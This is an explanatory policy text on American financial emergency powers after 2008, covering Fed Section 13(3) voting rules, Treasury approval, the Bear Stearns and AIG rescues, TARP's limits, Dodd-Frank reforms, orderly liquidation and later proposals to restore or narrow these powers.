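An approval rule can require a large majority of one body, the consent of several bodies, or both. American law has used all three for financial emergencies. The table includes orderly liquidation, a 2010 procedure for winding up a large failing financial firm outside bankruptcy.

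| Power | Who must agree | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) before July 2010 | Fed Board | Five governors; from 2002, all available governors if the matter could not wait for the others |
| Section 13(3) since July 2010 | Fed Board and Treasury Secretary | The same vote, plus the Secretary's prior approval |
| Systemic risk exception | FDIC board, Fed Board, and Treasury Secretary after consulting the President | Two-thirds of each board |
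| Orderly liquidation | Fed Board, FDIC board, and Treasury Secretary after consulting the President; also a federal judge if the firm objects | Two-thirds of the members then serving on each board |

The FDIC's place in the vote goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission when the firm being liquidated is a securities firm, and to the director of the Federal Insurance Office when it is an insurer.

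Getting many approvals need not take long. Officials collected every approval for the systemic risk exception over one weekend in March 2023. But each additional approver may refuse or be unreachable.

### The Bear Stearns vote

On the morning of Friday 14 March 2008, the Fed's Board met to decide whether to lend Bear Stearns enough to survive until the weekend. The loan needed five votes. On a full Board of seven, two members could have dissented or been absent, but two seats were vacant that March, so all five sitting members had to vote yes and one absence was enough to block the loan.

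The fifth governor, Frederic Mishkin, was on his way back from Helsinki, and his colleagues could not reach him.

The Fed had first thought of making a discount window loan to JPMorgan Chase's bank, which would pass the money on to Bear Stearns. Such a loan would ordinarily need no special vote. But Bear owned all the collateral, and JPMorgan's bank would owe the Fed nothing if Bear defaulted. The Board concluded that it was really lending to Bear, which was not a bank, and that it had to use Section 13(3).

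A 2002 amendment made the loan possible. Congress had passed it after the attacks of September 2001 in case some governors could not be reached during a crisis. Under the U.S. Code, the available governors may approve a Section 13(3) loan by unanimous vote if there are at least two of them and all take part. They must also agree that circumstances are unusual and exigent and that the borrower cannot get adequate credit elsewhere. The four governors made those findings, determined that the decision could not wait for Mishkin, and voted 4 to 0. The Board later sent a record of the decision to the congressional committees, as the amendment required.

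The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion that day against $13.8 billion of Bear's assets. It got the money back on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest. By Sunday afternoon, when the Board met to consider JPMorgan's purchase of Bear, all five governors were taking part, two by telephone, according to the minutes of the Federal Reserve (2008).

Without the amendment, the Fed would have had to find another legal route within hours or let a firm with $399 billion of assets default. Bear's managers had said they would probably have to file for bankruptcy that Friday. Congress had terrorism in mind when it wrote the exception, but the wording did not mention the cause of the absence, so it also covered an ordinary travel delay.

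Requiring a fraction of the sitting members would have avoided the problem. Two-thirds of five, rounded up, is four, and four members were available. In 2010 Congress required a fraction of the members "then serving" for orderly liquidation, but it kept the five-vote requirement in Section 13(3).

Fractions also have a drawback, because a depleted board can act on very few votes. From 1936 to November 2017, the Fed's Board seldom had fewer than five members and never fewer than four (Federal Register, 2017), but a few months later it had three. Two-thirds of three is two, which is very few people to commit hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2002 amendment instead requires all governors in office to agree when there are fewer than five. On a board of three, this prevents two governors from acting hastily on their own, but it gives each governor a veto.

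### The Treasury Secretary's veto

Since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury Secretary's prior approval to open any emergency lending program. Alvarez and colleagues describe this requirement as writing into law the way the Fed had already worked with the Treasury during the crisis.

The argument for giving the Treasury Secretary a veto is that taxpayers bear the losses on bad emergency loans, because the Fed hands its profits to the Treasury. Deciding which markets deserve credit is therefore partly a decision about public spending. Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years, while the Secretary answers to an elected president, so voters can hold someone accountable if a program goes wrong.

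Requiring the Treasury Secretary's approval reduces the Fed's independence, because he can bargain over his consent. He might withhold it until the Fed offers easier terms to a favored industry, or press the Fed to support borrowers it considers bad risks. The Fed has reason to go along because it will need his approval again.

Shared control can also blur responsibility, since each institution can blame the other for a program that fails. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) lists "The Problem of Joint Responsibility" as one of the faults. Under its revised framework, the Fed would act as the Treasury's agent when lending to non-banks. That would make it clear who had decided, but the Fed would lose all its independence in this area.

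Reporting requirements are a milder way to hold the Fed to account. The current text of Section 13(3), as published by the Federal Reserve, also requires the Fed to report to two congressional committees within seven days of any emergency loan. The report must give the justification, the recipients, the terms and the expected cost to taxpayers, and the Fed must update it every 30 days. These reports cannot stop a bad loan, but they do not delay lending.

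The Secretary can veto a Fed program for company debt but not the Fed's purchases of Treasury securities, and so had no formal say over $1.6 trillion of them. This is probably the right arrangement, because the Treasury is the borrower and would always like a buyer. The risk is that it would press the Fed to buy too much. Menand and Younger (2026) look for ways the Fed could keep the Treasury market orderly without letting the Treasury dominate its policy.

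### What a court could do about AIG

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It argued that Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to charge interest on a loan but not to take 79.9 percent of AIG.

Alvarez and colleagues set out several answers from the Fed's lawyers. Any lender may charge for risk, and private banks often take shares when they lend to a troubled company. The clause lets the Board attach "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" to a loan, and the Board had made a stake in AIG a condition of this loan. If the Fed had been limited to charging interest, shareholders who had done nothing to curb AIG's risks would have kept the gains from a public rescue.

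The case went to trial in 2014, and Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson testified. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had exceeded its authority. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding against the Fed. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue, and not to the shareholders. It did not decide whether the Fed may demand shares in return for an emergency loan.

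The suit made officials explain their terms under oath, but it did little to check the power. The appeals court ruled more than eight years after the loan and left the legal question open for the next crisis.

The reasoning about damages matters more for future cases. Almost any rescue leaves shareholders better off than bankruptcy would, so they will struggle to prove a loss even if the terms were illegal. A firm that the Fed refuses to help has a weaker case, because under Section 13(3) the Board "may" authorize a loan but doesn't have to. Lehman's creditors had no comparable claim. Review after the fact therefore puts almost no pressure on officials who refuse a rescue, and only a little on those who approve one.

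Congress provided for court review before an orderly liquidation begins. If the firm's directors object, the Treasury Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington, which has 24 hours to rule. The judge may reject the petition only if the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company is a financial firm in default or in danger of it. If the court doesn't rule in time, the liquidation goes ahead. The one-day limit suits the speed of a run, but no judge can examine a global bank's books in that time, so the hearing mainly guards against flagrant abuse.

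### When the power ends

A statute can set an end date for the power itself, or leave the power in place and require officials to close each program they open under it. Congress set an end date for TARP. Section 13(3) has no end date and requires only that the Fed end its programs in a "timely and orderly fashion".

Congress also released TARP's $700 billion in installments. The Treasury could use $250 billion at once and another $100 billion when the President certified that it was needed. For the last $350 billion, the President had to send Congress a written plan, and Congress had 15 days to block the money by joint resolution. President Bush made the request on 12 January 2009, on behalf of President-elect Obama. Three days later the Senate defeated a blocking resolution by 52 votes to 42. The House voted 270 to 155 to block the money the following week, but the Senate vote had already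 settled the matter.

The installments let Congress reconsider a program that had changed completely since the original vote, and gave it some leverage. To win over senators, Obama's advisers promised in writing to spend at least $50 billion on reducing foreclosures. But the Treasury would get the money unless Congress passed a resolution blocking it. The President could veto that resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

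The Treasury's authority to buy assets was due to lapse at the end of 2009. The act let the Secretary extend it to 3 October 2010, two years after the act became law, and Geithner did so. The authority ended on that date because only a new act of Congress could have extended it further, and few members wanted to vote for bank rescues again.

Alvarez and colleagues consider the loss serious, since officials in many other countries can still inject capital in a crisis. The history of Section 13(3) supports their view. If Senator Glass had not removed the two-year limit in 1932, the clause would have expired in 1934 unless Congress renewed it, and the Fed had used it so little that the case for renewal would have been weak. The Fed would then have had no authority to lend to Bear Stearns. An expiry date on the power suits a measure designed for one crisis, but it tends to end a standing authority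 in quiet years, when nobody sees the need for it.

An end date for an individual program is a much weaker limit, closer to a forecast, when the agency that sets it can also change it. The Congressional Research Service found that in 2008 the Fed often announced a size limit and an end date for a new program, then typically revised them as conditions changed. The Treasury also extended its guarantee of money market funds, which was supposed to last three months. These extensions may well have been right.

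Bond purchases are harder still to reverse, because someone has to decide to sell. Chavaz and colleagues find that central banks usually buy quickly and sell slowly, and that a substantial share of purchases meant to repair markets turn into quantitative easing when the economy weakens. Hammack proposes settling the exit plan before the first purchase and selling the holdings once the market is stable. For example, the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of British government bonds in September and October 2022 and had sold them all by mid-January 2023.

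### Making renewal harder each time

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry in "The Emergency Constitution", a 2004 article about emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two, while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency.

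Ackerman feared that politicians would keep renewing emergency powers to avoid blame for ending them too soon. A rising threshold removes that problem, because the emergency ends unless legislators renew it, and each successive renewal takes fewer votes to block. South Africa's constitution has a mild version, in which the National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by simple majority but needs 60 percent for later extensions.

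TARP's votes give a rough idea of how the ladder would work in a financial crisis. In October 2008 the bill won 61 percent of the votes cast in the House and 75 percent in the Senate. A two-month clock starting then would have required 60 percent in early December and 70 percent in early February 2009. In January, only 55 percent of the senators voting were willing to release more money. Some might have voted differently if the whole program had been about to lapse, but 70 percent looks unattainable. TARP would probably have ended in February, while bank shares were still falling toward their March low.

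Ackerman's ladder also fits powers of coercion better than promises of support in a financial panic. He wanted to limit detention without trial, where each extra month harms the people held. A rescue fund works largely by reassuring creditors. If they knew that 31 senators could cut it off in eight weeks, they would have a reason to withdraw their money in the seventh.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has the opposite bias. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four emergencies, one declared by President Roosevelt in 1933, were still in force and that some 470 statutes gave presidents extra powers during an emergency. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

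In practice renewal became routine. President Carter declared the first emergency under the act in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Several dozen other emergencies have accumulated, most of them declared to support economic sanctions. For decades Congress ignored the six-monthly reviews.

Part of the explanation is a court decision that the drafters did not foresee. The original act let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in an immigration case, that Congress must present such decisions to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, whereas under Ackerman's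 plan the president would soon need a supermajority to continue one.

Congress first tested the amended rule in 2019, when both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds it needed. In 2023 Congress passed a joint resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before President Biden had planned to let it expire, and Biden signed it.

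## Narrowing a power after its use: what Congress removed and added after 2008

A legislature can also keep an emergency power in law and remove only the uses it disliked. Congress began doing this during the panic of 2008, when the act that created TARP on 3 October barred the Treasury from repeating the money market guarantee it had announced two weeks earlier. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad overhaul of financial regulation, rewrote the emergency powers of the Fed and the FDIC. It also cut TARP's ceiling to $475 billion and created the orderly liquidation procedure.

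### From any borrower to a class of borrowers

Section 13(3) used to let the Federal Reserve lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". Congress replaced those words with any "participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility". In the current text, as the Federal Reserve publishes it, a program is not broad-based if it is meant to help a "single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy or is structured to remove assets from such a company's balance sheet.

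The clause about removing assets was a response to Maiden Lane, a company the Fed created in 2008 to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. Because Section 13(3) allowed only loans, the Fed lent $29 billion to Maiden Lane, which bought Bear's troubled assets. The Fed set up two more such companies to buy assets from AIG and its trading partners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fed's commercial paper program also worked through a company the Fed controlled. Congress still allowed the Fed to lend through such companies, except to help a single firm.

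Congress did not say how many firms a program must include to be broad-based. The Fed's first draft rule, in December 2013, mostly repeated the statute, and several commenters objected that the Fed could group two failing firms and call them a program. In August 2014 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, joined other members of both parties in asking for tighter limits. According to *House and Senate Members Ask Fed to Tighten Emergency Lending Proposals* (2014), they complained in their letter of more than $13 trillion in emergency loans.

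That figure is hard to reconcile with the $710 billion peak in Section 13(3) credit unless each renewal of a short loan counts as a new loan. By that method, a dealer that borrows $1 billion overnight and renews the loan for 100 days has borrowed $100 billion, though it never owes more than $1 billion. The letter's claim about the draft rule was better supported, since the draft had left the Fed a great deal of discretion.

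The Fed adopted its final rule on 30 November 2015, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* (2015). In the published text, the Federal Reserve (2015) sets three conditions for a broad-based program:

- It must provide cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system.
- Its purpose must not be to help any number of specific companies avoid failure.
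- At least five borrowers must be eligible.

The minimum of five eligible borrowers, which matched a bill then before Congress, matters less than the condition about the program's purpose. A program to rescue six named firms would meet the minimum but still be illegal. A program that nobody uses can qualify, because the rule counts eligible borrowers rather than actual ones.

The minimum is also easier to change than the rest. It appears only in the Fed's regulation, which the Fed can amend after consulting the Treasury. In an emergency, the Fed can shorten or skip the usual public comment period. Only Congress can remove the ban on lending to a single company.

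### Insolvent borrowers

Congress barred insolvent firms from emergency programs, but counted a firm as insolvent only if it was already in bankruptcy, orderly liquidation or another insolvency proceeding. The damaged bank in the earlier example, with $80 of assets and $90 of debts, would not be barred as insolvent unless a proceeding had begun.

The 2015 rule goes further and treats a borrower as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts on time during the previous 90 days. This is close to the test creditors must meet to force a debtor into bankruptcy. The Board or the lending Reserve Bank may also find a borrower insolvent based on its audited accounts or other records.

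The 90-day test would catch a company in slow decline but miss most firms facing a run, because a firm that borrows overnight can usually pay in full until the day its lenders stop lending. Bear Stearns was still paying its creditors on the Thursday evening when its managers called the Fed. The only part of the rule likely to exclude a damaged bank in a run is therefore the officials' judgment of its accounts, which they would have to make when market prices are least reliable.

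For the other tests, the Fed may rely on a signed statement from the borrower's chief executive. The executive must state that the firm is not in an insolvency proceeding and has been paying its debts, but need not state that its assets exceed its debts. If the executive knowingly lies, the loan is due at once and the Fed must refer the case to law enforcement. The Fed defends this shortcut as a way to lend quickly to many borrowers, which is reasonable for a program with a hundred or more borrowers.

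The rule also forbids lending to a healthy firm that plans to pass the money to an insolvent one. Companies in conservatorship, where an appointee runs a troubled firm to preserve its assets, are ineligible too. That restriction would have excluded Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after the government took control of them in September 2008.

### Collateral, price and closing dates

Dodd-Frank kept the requirement that a loan be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank. It added that the Fed's procedures must be designed to protect taxpayers from losses, and that a Reserve Bank must assign a lendable value to all collateral. For example, a Reserve Bank might count $100 of bonds as $90, so the loan is still covered if the bonds lose a tenth of their value. The Fed noted that Reserve Banks had long done this, and it declined to list the kinds of collateral they could accept.

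The Fed agreed to charge a penalty rate, which the rule defines as a premium over the market rate in normal times. This may be well below the market rate during a panic. Suppose a company usually pays 1 percentage point above the expected overnight rate to borrow for three months, and a panic raises this to 5 points. A Fed loan at 3 points above the overnight rate would be attractive during the panic and too expensive afterwards. The Fed's 2008 commercial paper program worked this way, charging between 1 and 3 points above the expected overnight rate.

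Each program must close within a year of its first loan unless five governors and the Treasury Secretary agree to renew it, for up to a year at a time. The Board must also review each program at least every six months. One commenter wanted the Fed to seek a joint resolution of Congress before opening a program. The Fed refused, noting that Congress had chosen to require such a resolution for certain FDIC actions in the same act but not for the Fed's programs.

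### Reports to Congress and the naming of borrowers

The act that created TARP first required the Fed to report emergency loans to Congress within seven days and provide updates every 60 days. Dodd-Frank kept the seven-day deadline but required updates every 30 days. The Fed's chair may ask that only the leaders of the two congressional committees see the borrowers' names. Congress also expanded the Government Accountability Office's right to audit emergency lending. The office may look for favoritism or weak collateral policies, but may not judge whether a program made economic sense.

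The Fed must publish borrowers' names a year after a program closes or two years after it stops lending, whichever comes first. It had to publish its records from the crisis itself on 1 December 2010. Dodd-Frank also requires the Fed to disclose discount window loans about two years after making them.

Publishing borrowers' names could make stigma worse. The Congressional Research Service judges that stigma was largely not a problem for the emergency programs of 2008. But borrowers then expected the Fed to keep their names secret, and they now know that it can't.

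The delay in naming borrowers should remove much of the danger of disclosure. The Fed's program for primary dealers opened in March 2008 and stopped lending in February 2010. Under the current rule, the public would have learned in early 2011 that a dealer had borrowed almost three years before, and that dealer would have been one of 18 named. Disclosure that late could embarrass a firm's managers but would be unlikely to start a run.

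A leak from the early report is more worrying because creditors could learn of the loan while the borrower is still in trouble. Small programs are probably the most exposed, because if only five firms are eligible and one is known to be weak, outsiders can guess who borrowed without seeing a list.

### FDIC guarantees and the vote of Congress

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), officials invoked the systemic risk exception five times in 2008 and 2009, but never for a bank in receivership, in which the FDIC takes control of a failed bank. They used it to share possible losses on $306 billion of Citigroup's assets while Citigroup stayed open. They also used it for two programs available to every bank, including healthy ones. One guaranteed new bank debt, and the other insured business checking accounts above the normal limit.

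Congress has since confined the exception to banks in receivership. The FDIC can still protect all the depositors of a bank it has closed, as it did in 2023, but it can't use the exception to keep a bank like Citigroup open.

The FDIC also may not use the exception for a widely available debt guarantee. Dodd-Frank gave it a separate power to offer one during a liquidity event, described in the U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023). Once the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury Secretary agree that such an event exists, the Secretary sets a ceiling on the total amount and the President asks Congress to approve the plan. The FDIC may not guarantee any debt under this power until Congress passes a joint resolution, and it needs another to raise the ceiling.

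The statute sets a timetable for the Senate:

| Days after the request reaches Congress | What happens |
|---|---|
| By day 2 | The Senate reconvenes if it has been away |
| By day 3 | A member introduces the resolution, in wording fixed by the statute |
| Days 4 to 7 | Any senator may move to take it up, without debate on the motion |
| After at most 10 hours of debate | The Senate votes, with no amendments allowed |

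A filibuster can't block the resolution, and the Senate could approve it on the fourth or fifth day. But the statute sets no deadline for the House, which rejected TARP in 2008. The ban on amendments saves time but rules out additions like those that helped TARP pass.

Asking Congress could also make a run worse. The public would learn from the request that officials had found a serious shortage of funding, several days before anyone knew whether Congress would approve the guarantee. A creditor whose loan to a bank came due in those days would have a strong reason to take the money and wait. The FDIC's 2008 guarantee avoided this problem because officials already had the authority when they announced it.

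In return, Congress gave the FDIC clearer legal authority. The new power expressly covers bank holding companies and their affiliates, so lawyers no longer need to rely on a strained reading of a rule about failed banks. Participating firms must pay fees to cover expected losses, and if the fees fall short, those firms pay the difference rather than banks that stayed out.

The FDIC's solvency test is also stricter than the Fed's. A firm qualifies only if its assets are worth more than its debts. The damaged bank could pass the formal tests for a Fed loan but would not qualify for an FDIC guarantee. The stricter test makes sense in principle, since a guarantee usually comes without collateral, but it makes the FDIC's program harder to run because someone has to value every participant's assets during a panic.

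Dodd-Frank instead extended the existing guarantee of business checking accounts for a limited time, and Congress then let it lapse. The act also excluded such guarantees from its definition of a debt guarantee program, so the new authority for those programs could not be used to guarantee the accounts until a 2020 amendment changed the wording.

Congress took a milder approach after the exception was used in 2023. A later law requires a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank and widens the Government Accountability Office's review, but does not change the exception's scope.

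### The ban on using the Treasury's currency fund

One sentence of the rescue law bars the Treasury Secretary from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a currency fund, to set up "any future guaranty programs" for money market funds (U.S. Code, *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*). The same section required the Treasury to repay the fund out of TARP for anything the existing money market guarantee cost.

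Congress objected chiefly to the source of the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* calls the guarantee "novel and controversial" because it pledged the fund for a purpose not directly related to the value of the dollar. Congress objected before anyone knew whether the guarantee would lose money. It ended in September 2009 without paying a claim, after collecting about $1.2 billion in fees.

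The ban covers only the use Congress had already seen and leaves in place the broad discretion that made that use possible. It does not stop the Secretary from using the fund to guarantee some other kind of debt, or from pledging it to absorb the Fed's losses on an emergency program. A Treasury lawyer looking for money in a crisis would still start with the same fund. Congress also suspended the ban for nine months in 2020.

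### What Congress added: orderly liquidation

The Fed had justified its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG by arguing that bankruptcy would have spread their losses through the financial system. Dodd-Frank offered another way to handle such a failure. Its orderly liquidation authority lets the FDIC take over a financial firm and close it, much as it closes a failed bank. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Bernanke wrote that with this authority the Fed's ability to lend to individual troubled firms "was no longer needed and, appropriately, was eliminated".

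The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* allows the Treasury Secretary to appoint the FDIC as receiver after the required votes. The receiver takes over the powers of the firm's directors and shareholders. It collects what the firm is owed, manages and sells its assets, and can move the sound parts to a temporary company called a bridge.

The FDIC prefers to take over only the parent company and let its subsidiaries keep operating. Suppose a group has $100 billion of assets. Its subsidiaries owe $85 billion, much of it short-term, and the parent owes $10 billion on long-term bonds, which leaves $5 billion of capital. The group then loses $9 billion.

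The FDIC moves the subsidiaries to a bridge company and leaves the bonds behind. The bridge has $91 billion of assets against $85 billion of debts, so it can pay the subsidiaries' creditors in full. The shareholders lose everything. The bondholders, who were owed $10 billion, share the remaining $6 billion and lose 40 percent. If the subsidiaries' lenders understand this arrangement in advance, they have much less reason to run.

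Orderly liquidation also delays the cancellation of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other price or event. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a firm's trading partners can cancel most of these contracts immediately, but in an orderly liquidation they must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day. This gives the FDIC time to transfer the contracts to the bridge company.

The Treasury can lend the FDIC working cash. During the first 30 days, the FDIC may generally borrow up to 10 percent of the value of the group's assets. After valuing them, it may borrow up to 90 percent of what is available to repay the loan. The FDIC first repays the Treasury from the firm's assets. If they fall short, it must recover the rest from creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation under bankruptcy law, and then from other large financial firms. The act forbids any loss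 to taxpayers.

When a single firm fails, this approach is an improvement on the choices officials had in 2008, because it keeps useful businesses running and makes shareholders and bondholders bear the losses. It has yet to be tested on a large global firm, since officials did not use it in the crises of 2020 or 2023.

The liquidation procedure works less well in a general panic because it makes some creditors lose money. When a failed group's bondholders lose 40 percent, anyone holding bonds in a similar firm has a reason to sell, and that firm's short-term lenders may leave before they learn whether the FDIC would spare them. Each liquidation gives creditors new evidence that they can lose money, so it doesn't calm the market as a guarantee does. The procedure also does nothing for solvent firms, because the Treasury Secretary can start it only when a company is in default or in danger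 of default.

The FDIC would also struggle to run several large financial groups at once. In September 2008, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Lehman, AIG and Washington Mutual all failed or needed rescue within about three weeks. The FDIC's early borrowing limit could be too low in a run. In the example, it could borrow $10 billion, but lenders might withdraw $30 billion from the subsidiaries in the first week. The FDIC would then need other sources of cash, such as discount window loans to any sound banks in the group.

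### Five actions of 2008 under the later law

The table tests five of the government's responses to the crisis against the law after 2010, leaving aside the temporary changes of 2020.

| Action in 2008 | Allowed? | Deciding rule | Closest lawful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed loans for Bear Stearns: $12.9 billion overnight funding, then $29 billion to buy assets | No | Section 13(3) lending must be broad-based | A program for all primary dealers, or orderly liquidation |
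| Fed loan to AIG of up to $85 billion | No | Section 13(3) lending must be broad-based | Orderly liquidation of the parent company |
| Fed commercial paper program, peak $348 billion | Yes, with the Treasury Secretary's approval | It served a whole market and 120 participants used it | The same program, renewed after a year |
| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | No | The Exchange Stabilization Fund ban | Fed loans against the funds' assets |
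| FDIC guarantee of new bank debt | Only after a vote of Congress | The joint resolution requirement | Fed lending while Congress decides |

The Fed's explanation of the 2015 rule confirms the first three results. It says the rule would have forbidden the Bear Stearns and AIG loans and allowed the commercial paper program. It adds that the Fed couldn't have rescued both Bear and AIG through a single program.

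Bear Stearns is a harder case than it appears in the table. The firm was a primary dealer, and on Sunday 16 March 2008 the Fed opened a lending program for all primary dealers. If the program had opened three days earlier, Bear could have borrowed against good collateral like any other dealer. Under current law, such a program's legality would depend on its purpose. The Board could point to evidence that dealers in general were losing their funding. A critic could reply that the Board acted when it did because one of them was about to fail. Both statements would be true, and the rule has no provision for a program with two purposes.

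A lending program for dealers would have given Bear Stearns more time, but the firm still might not have found a buyer. JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear with the Fed financing $29 billion of Bear's troubled assets, and the Fed could not provide that kind of financing again under any reading of current law.

AIG had no similar option, because it was not a primary dealer and no obvious class of firms shared its problem. Under today's law, the FDIC could take over the parent company, while state regulators would remain responsible for any insolvent insurance subsidiaries. Had this been possible in 2008, the bank trading partners that the rescue paid in full might have taken losses. Whether that would have been better depends on how many of them could have absorbed the losses in the week after Lehman failed.

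Money market funds could still get substantial help from the Fed. Its 2008 program, which peaked at $152 billion, lent banks the money to buy the funds' commercial paper, and the 2015 rule expressly permits such a program. These loans help a fund sell its assets for cash, but they can't cover a loss like the one the Reserve Primary Fund took on Lehman's debt.

Congress therefore let the Fed keep lending to a market without a congressional vote, but required officials to seek one before guaranteeing bank debt or money market funds. If Judge is right that a guarantee can stop a run whatever its cause, the remedy that requires a vote is the stronger of the two. Congress had a reason to treat them differently, because a guarantee can commit the public to cover trillions of dollars of private debt with a short announcement. That is a larger decision than making a secured loan, and it warrants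 a legislature's attention more.

### Attempts to go further

Some members of Congress thought the Fed still had too much discretion. Jeb Hensarling, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed to rein in the Fed's emergency lending authority". The Fed does still decide when circumstances are unusual, what collateral is good enough and, within its own rule, which firms count as a class.

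H.R. 3189, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, would have narrowed each of these choices. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 3189, FORM Act of 2015* (2015) contains the following changes to Section 13(3):

- At least nine of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents would have to approve, as well as five governors and the Treasury Secretary.
- The circumstances would have to threaten the financial stability of the United States.
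- Only financial firms could borrow.
- The Board and every federal banking regulator responsible for a borrower would have to certify that it was solvent. The chief executive's statement would no longer be enough.
- The Fed would have to set rules for acceptable collateral, including independent appraisals, and could not accept the borrower's own shares.
- A formula would set a minimum interest rate.

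Any four Reserve Bank presidents could have blocked a program under this plan. The bill applied the same requirement to the emergency procedure for an incomplete Board, so on the Friday morning when the Fed could not reach Mishkin, officials would have needed nine presidents as well as the four available governors. Officials could probably have gathered the presidents on a conference call in time, but the presidents are an odd choice for this oversight role. Their banks' directors choose them with the Board's approval, so they answer to voters even less directly than the governors, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms.

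The interest rate formula was potentially more damaging. It added the secondary discount rate, which the Fed charges weaker banks, to the gap between yields on distressed corporate bonds and on government debt, both averaged over 90 days. Investors commonly call a bond distressed when it yields at least 10 percentage points more than Treasuries. On that definition, every emergency loan would have cost more than 10 percent, even for a sound firm with excellent collateral. AIG's first loan was about as expensive, and the Fed soon had to cut the loan's rate.

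The financial-firms requirement would have excluded the manufacturers and other businesses that could sell their debt to the commercial paper program. The solvency requirement would have made the Board certify that each remaining borrower was solvent before lending. That is reasonable for one large loan, but would take a long time in a program with more than a hundred participants.

Yellen (2015), then the Fed's chair, wrote to House leaders on 16 November that the bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". She wrote mostly about the bill's plan to tie interest rates to a formula and did not go through the emergency lending clauses one by one. Her claim is too strong if taken literally, because the Fed could still have opened broad programs for financial firms. It is more accurate as a prediction, since few sound firms would have borrowed at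 the minimum rate.

The House passed the bill that week by 241 votes to 185, and the White House threatened a veto, according to the mortgage trade publication DS News. The bill did not become law. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor, opposed further limits, arguing that nobody can predict where the next threat will arise. He thought Dodd-Frank had "struck a reasonable balance".

In 2017 the House passed another bill, H.R. 10, that would have tightened Section 13(3) again and repealed orderly liquidation. It also failed to become law. Under the bill, the Fed could not have lent to a firm like AIG, and the FDIC would have lost the procedure that Bernanke had accepted as the replacement, leaving bankruptcy as the main option once more.

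## Deciding whether to restore the lost powers: the crisis managers' warnings and the replies

While the House was voting to narrow the government's emergency powers further, the officials who had used them in 2008 were asking Congress to restore those already lost. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed during the panic and became Treasury Secretary in January 2009, made the fullest case in his Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2016. The IMF published the lecture as *Are We Safer?* (2017). *Are We Safe Yet?* (2016), his adaptation of it for *Foreign Affairs*, concludes that the American economy had become "less vulnerable to a modest crisis but more vulnerable to an extreme one".

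### What the crisis managers want back

Geithner looks at how prone the financial system is to runs, how far the government can still cut interest rates or spend, and which emergency powers officials hold. He reports that the system had become less prone to runs. Deposits made up 86 percent of American banks' liabilities in 2016, up from 72 percent in 2008, and banks had raised roughly $500 billion of new common stock. He was gloomier about interest rates, because the Fed usually cuts its rate by three to five percentage points even in a mild recession, and in 2016 it had almost no room to cut. That worry is now dated, since the Fed raised its rate above 5 percent in 2023, but his complaint about emergency powers does not depend on interest rates.

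He wants officials to be able to lend wherever creditors could run on large short-term debts, guarantee the debts of firms at the core of the system, and inject capital into those firms. He also wants them to be able to wind down large failing firms and supply dollars to foreign central banks. American officials already hold the last two powers. Their powers fall short on guarantees, capital, and loans to single firms outside banking.

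Geithner's case for guarantees starts from a weakness in central bank loans. The Fed protects itself by lending less than the collateral is worth, a reduction called a haircut. The sound bank in the earlier example has $10 in cash, $90 of loans and $90 of deposits. If the Fed applies a 20 percent haircut, the bank can borrow $72 against its loans. Together with its cash, that lets it pay out $82, so the holders of the last $8 of deposits still have a reason to withdraw early. Geithner says creditors understood in 2008 that the Fed's loans fell short of a full guarantee, and that they kept running even when the Fed was lending very aggressively. He calls the FDIC's guarantee critical to limiting the run.

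In September 2018 Geithner and his fellow crisis managers, Ben Bernanke and Henry Paulson, took the argument to a wider public. In the *New York Times* article *What We Need to Fight the Next Financial Crisis*, they urged Congress to restore the tools it had taken away (Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson, 2018). Ryan Cooper, who attacked the article in *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout* for The Week, lists the weakened powers they complained about: the FDIC's guarantees of bank debt, the Fed's emergency loans and the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds.

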